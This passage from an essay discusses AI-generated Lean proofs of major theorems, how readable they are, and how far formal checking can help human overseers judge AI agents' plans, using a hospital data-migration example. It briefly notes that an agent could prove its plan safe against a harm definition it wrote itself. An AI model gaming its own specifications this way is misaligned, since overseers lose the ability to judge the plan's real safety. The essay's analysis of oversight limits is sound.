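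*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures something similar, the share of the possible saving from repeated material that an author has achieved. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of it and human research code 61%. OpenAI's proofs usually achieve less than Mathlib's. They also have two to four times as much to save, mostly because they are longer and use a lot of automation (commands that search for small steps and write out the results). Without automation, they have 1.5 times as much to save, so much of the excess is routine output that a person could skip. The measure covers only repetition, so it can't show whether an author missed a better idea.

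According to Barlark's summary, review and maintenance shorten human-written proofs by only a few percent over several years. AI-written proofs have much more to cut, and models can help cut it. Hales mentions an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that went from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passes on a complaint that experts found most or all of OpenAI's papers hard to read, although Claude produced a better-written version of one when asked. So some of the difficulty exists only because nobody asked the model to write for a reader.

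Rewriting a proof doesn't always make it easy to understand. Removing repetition saves readers time but doesn't reduce the number of new ideas. A long deduction can also remain hard to follow even if a short program would find it, because the program's length doesn't measure how much work the deduction takes.

### Whether a proof needs a reader

Some mathematicians think a proof nobody understands is hardly worth having. A blog published the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) hours before the joint statement. The association objects that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that it is correct. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something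 people can share and understand, so the Lean code doesn't qualify.

The doubt about correctness is the weakest part of this case. Nobody expects full certainty from human proofs, which often have gaps and small mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede themselves point out. The Riemann proof has been checked more thoroughly than almost any proof that people have only read. Whether to call it a "proof" is largely a matter of terminology.

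In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticise, generalise and use it. Because that process depends on human attention, DeMillo and Lipton worry that if hundreds of unreadable papers arrive at once, people may not find the few that matter, even if every one is correct.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that nobody can separate understanding from usefulness. Mathematicians who lack understanding can't simply ask a machine for what they need to know, because they can't work out what that is. Lamb has the same problem with code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem.

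Bessis (2026) writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. He wrote this in April, before the autumn's proofs, but it applies to them directly. Lean's kernel can't check whether a proof's definitions are the right ones, so even if AI does the proving, a person still needs to understand enough to judge the definitions.

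Letovsky, who wrote a thesis in the 1980s on how computers might understand programs, is more optimistic. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) describes the complaints about AI proofs as moving the goalposts, as people did after computers learned to play chess. He suggests that an obscure proof may have a clearer equivalent, and that the best simple measure of clarity is size relative to a shared library. A proof that uses terms its readers already know takes them little effort to follow. The shortened Riemann proof supports the idea that obscure proofs may have clearer equivalents. A longer "readable edition" counts somewhat against measuring clarity by size, although Letovsky allows that size may not be the only criterion.

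The two sides agree more than they appear to. Letovsky also wants proofs that people can understand, and differs mainly in expecting machines to help write them. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao asks mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digesting proofs. Tao thinks the most valuable stage comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

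The Lean check is enough for an overseer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. She needs to understand some of the reasoning if she has to choose the next problem or decide whether the same method is safe to use elsewhere.

### Questions with no formal statement

Mathematicians can agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says without having a proof of it, but very few of the questions overseers face have a meaning that people agree on before they know the answer.

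Suppose an AI agent proposes a plan to move a hospital's patient records to a new system, and someone has to decide whether the plan is safe. Part of that question can be stated as a precise claim about a program, such as "Every record in the old system will also be in the new one." Lean could check a proof of that claim, and the proof would cover every possible set of records.

Even a narrow claim about software, such as "this program never leaks a password", can be hard to state. If the program takes slightly longer to reject a nearly correct password than a wildly wrong one, an attacker who measures the delay can work out the password piece by piece. If "leak" is defined as covering only what the program prints, a proof of the claim would be valid and pass every checker even though the program is still open to this attack.

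The question "Is this plan safe?" is much broader. It includes whether a nurse on a night shift can find a patient's allergies in the new system, what happens if the power fails halfway through, and how much delay is acceptable to reduce the risk of error. Doctors, managers and patients may disagree about these things, and Mathlib has no vetted definition of "harm" for them to use. The agent could write its own definition and prove that its plan satisfies it. But if that definition were 5,600 lines long, the overseer would have to understand those lines before she could use the proof to decide whether to approve the plan.
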